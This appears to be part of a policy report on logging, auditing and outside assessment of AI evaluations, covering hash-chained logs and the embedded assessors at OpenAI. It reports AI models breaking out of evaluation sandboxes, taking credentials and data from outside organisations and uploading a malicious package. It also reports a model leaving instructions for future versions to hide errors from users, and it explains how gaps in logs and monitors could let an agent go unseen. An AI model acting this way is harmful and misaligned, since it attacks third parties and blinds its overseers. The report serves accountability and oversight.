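Suppose a run produces 1,000 records and the auditor holds H₁₀₀₀. Someone later edits record 400 to remove a command that scanned an outside network. When the auditor recalculates the chain, H₄₀₀ and every later hash are different, so the final hash no longer matches the auditor's copy. Deleting a record, inserting one or swapping two has the same effect. The hourly hashes also show roughly when the altered record was written, because the first mismatch comes soon after it. The auditor doesn't need to see the transcript during the run, and the hash reveals nothing useful about its contents.

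Without the fourth step, the chain offers little protection against an insider. Someone who controls the whole log could alter record 400 and recalculate the 601 affected hashes in a moment. Records written since the last hash went to the auditor are exposed in the same way. The chain also can't restore the original text, so a developer needs write-once storage as well.

Neither method can reveal an event that nobody logged. When a software setting switched off both the biological filters and their logs for Anthropic's contractors, a hash chain would have passed every check because the missing entries were never written. An entry that was false when it was written would also pass. Investigators have to compare records from separate systems to find gaps. If the firewall counted 40 outside connections and the transcript contains 38, two are missing from the transcript. An agent that got round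 both systems would leave no discrepancy.

### Reading what the developer keeps

Anthropic had the transcript of an April 2026 attack but did not discover it had happened until July. OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had identified three incidents by the second day.

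Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs. A random 1% sample of runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A 95% chance would have required reviewing about 39% of all runs. A developer looking for rare and serious faults therefore has to search all the transcripts, although sampling works for common faults.

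People can't read so many transcripts, so AI models do most of the searching, but their work can be unreliable. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, says the output of the AI agents that helped him was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A developer can test its automated reader by planting a few staged violations among the transcripts and counting how many the reader finds.

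Anthropic has extended its automated review to most internal use of agents, and OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

#### The criticism from Congress

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about the incidents and found its reply of 24 August "insufficient". In a second letter, on 2 September, he pointed out that Anthropic had started searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw nothing in the reply to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and whose job it was to review them. Anthropic had also not fully answered his question about whether there had been only three incidents, since the January attack was a fourth.

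Anthropic had called its review proactive and stressed that the affected organisations had not noticed the attacks. It also admitted that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In its reply to Casar, Anthropic maintained that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar answered that no outsider could test this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

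Casar was right about the delay, because an automated search of existing records found the attacks within two days once Anthropic decided to look. His demand that Anthropic release the logs is harder to meet, because Claude extracted working credentials and customer-facing companies' data in the incidents, and a full transcript could help someone repeat the attack. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and said it was discussing a review in which METR would see all of them. That would largely answer Casar, provided METR could publish its view of whether the safeguards would have worked.

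### Telling the people affected

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It had reached two of the three by the time it published its report on 30 July. It also gave the operators of PyPI, the Python software registry, details of the malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then took. Anthropic's report does not mention contacting whoever ran the other 14.

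Three days is reasonable, since EU data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to inform the regulator. But nobody looked until about three months after the earliest incident. Claude had used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, so other attackers could have entered the same way while the owners knew nothing.

Reviewers could require every approval for a risky run to name the person who will notify outsiders and the deadline for doing so. The notice should give the time of the intrusion, the systems the model reached, the data it took and the addresses it used, so that the systems' owner can search its own logs. It should also list any copies the developer still holds, since a transcript of a break-in may contain the victim's passwords or customer records. The victim should be able to have these copies destroyed once they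 are no longer needed for the investigation.

### Outputs that affect later training

A developer may use a run's outputs to train or grade other models, so a mistake in handling them can spread to those models. Anthropic discovered in spring 2026 that, in a fraction of its training runs, it had accidentally trained on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

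When Anthropic rebuilt its training environments in April, it added technical protections against a repeat, but these can't undo the effect on models already trained this way. For those models, innocent reasoning in a transcript is weaker evidence of innocent intentions, which affects every later test that relies on reading transcripts. The custodian should therefore record beside each checkpoint whether its training included the chain of thought.

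A model's outputs can also influence later models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If a developer trained a later model on those instructions, or let it read them, it might follow them.

The custodian can label every file with the model that wrote it, the purpose of the run and whether anyone may train on it. The software that assembles training data can then reject files that lack permission. Benchmark creators often also add a unique string of characters, which lets developers find copies that have lost their labels.

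### What OpenAI's embedded assessors may see and publish

Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce agreed in November to assess OpenAI from inside the company, and they depend on it for nearly all their evidence. thezvi quotes the terms for the first three, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
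| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer (six people, four months) | Selected code, training data, results and checkpoints, and approved employees | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
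| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks from early December) | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases | One report, with possible redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the model's internal activity | "Deep access" to models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

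OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI may not withhold or redact something merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

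#### Facts that employees disclose

Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor failed for a whole weekend, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from published hearsay, since engineers can be mistaken. But it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report, and readers may learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo would not need OpenAI's confirmation if it could find the weekend's gap in the monitoring records. Complete records that nobody can secretly alter therefore make an assessor more independent.

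OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee outside the approved group therefore can't raise a concern with them in confidence.

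#### The pledge of employee-like access

According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company on 12 September to embedding outside evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

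The November terms do not amount to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI admitted METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although Amodei had given evaluators that task.

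In the same article, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the July attack. He thinks the company is quietly abandoning the pledge. The 2027 assessment will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than either side's statements.

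The new terms improve on those from the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had. Under the new terms, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

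An assessor can make redactions much less misleading by stating whether the redacted material was important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that none of it was, except where noted. Such a statement can't help when the assessor isn't allowed to discuss a subject at all. For example, Transluce's published findings will cover only released models, but the July attack began with unreleased ones.

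### Open records and restricted ones

Another laboratory needs the prompts, tools, settings and scoring rules to repeat an experiment, and the model's answers to find mistakes in the scoring. Publishing everything would make the result easiest to check, but it could also spread instructions for an attack, expose trade secrets or reveal private information.

Dangerous content rarely needs to be public for a result to be credible. If a model has written instructions for handling a pathogen, a second group of qualified graders can score them inside the developer's secure system and publish their scores beside the first group's. Readers can then judge how closely the scores agree without seeing the instructions.

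Trade secrets are harder to handle because the developer decides what counts as one. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry confidential information to rivals. This concern is fair for a model's design, but much less so for the number of times the model left its sandbox. Developers could agree before the run never to redact certain facts, including the number of runs, the number of violations and the time taken to respond.

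Sometimes a tester needs to keep its test questions secret from the developer. OpenAI has offered outside testers of its models "zero-data retention where needed", which prevents the company from storing those questions. The tester may then hold the only transcript, and should send hashes of it to a third party so that OpenAI can later check that nobody has edited it since.

Privacy also conflicts with write-once storage, because a person may have a legal right to have their data erased. The custodian can encrypt personal details before storing them and keep the key elsewhere. Destroying the key makes the details unreadable but leaves the encrypted text in place, so the hash chain still matches.

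Hashes can help with redacted transcripts too. The developer hashes each message separately, together with a random string, and publishes all the hashes at the start. If it later releases a message and its random string, anyone can confirm that the text is the original. The random string prevents someone from hashing a list of company names to discover which one a short redacted message contained.

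The developer should also set a date for reviewing each restriction. Details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once the software's owner has fixed it and users have updated, but instructions for making a pathogen may remain dangerous for decades.
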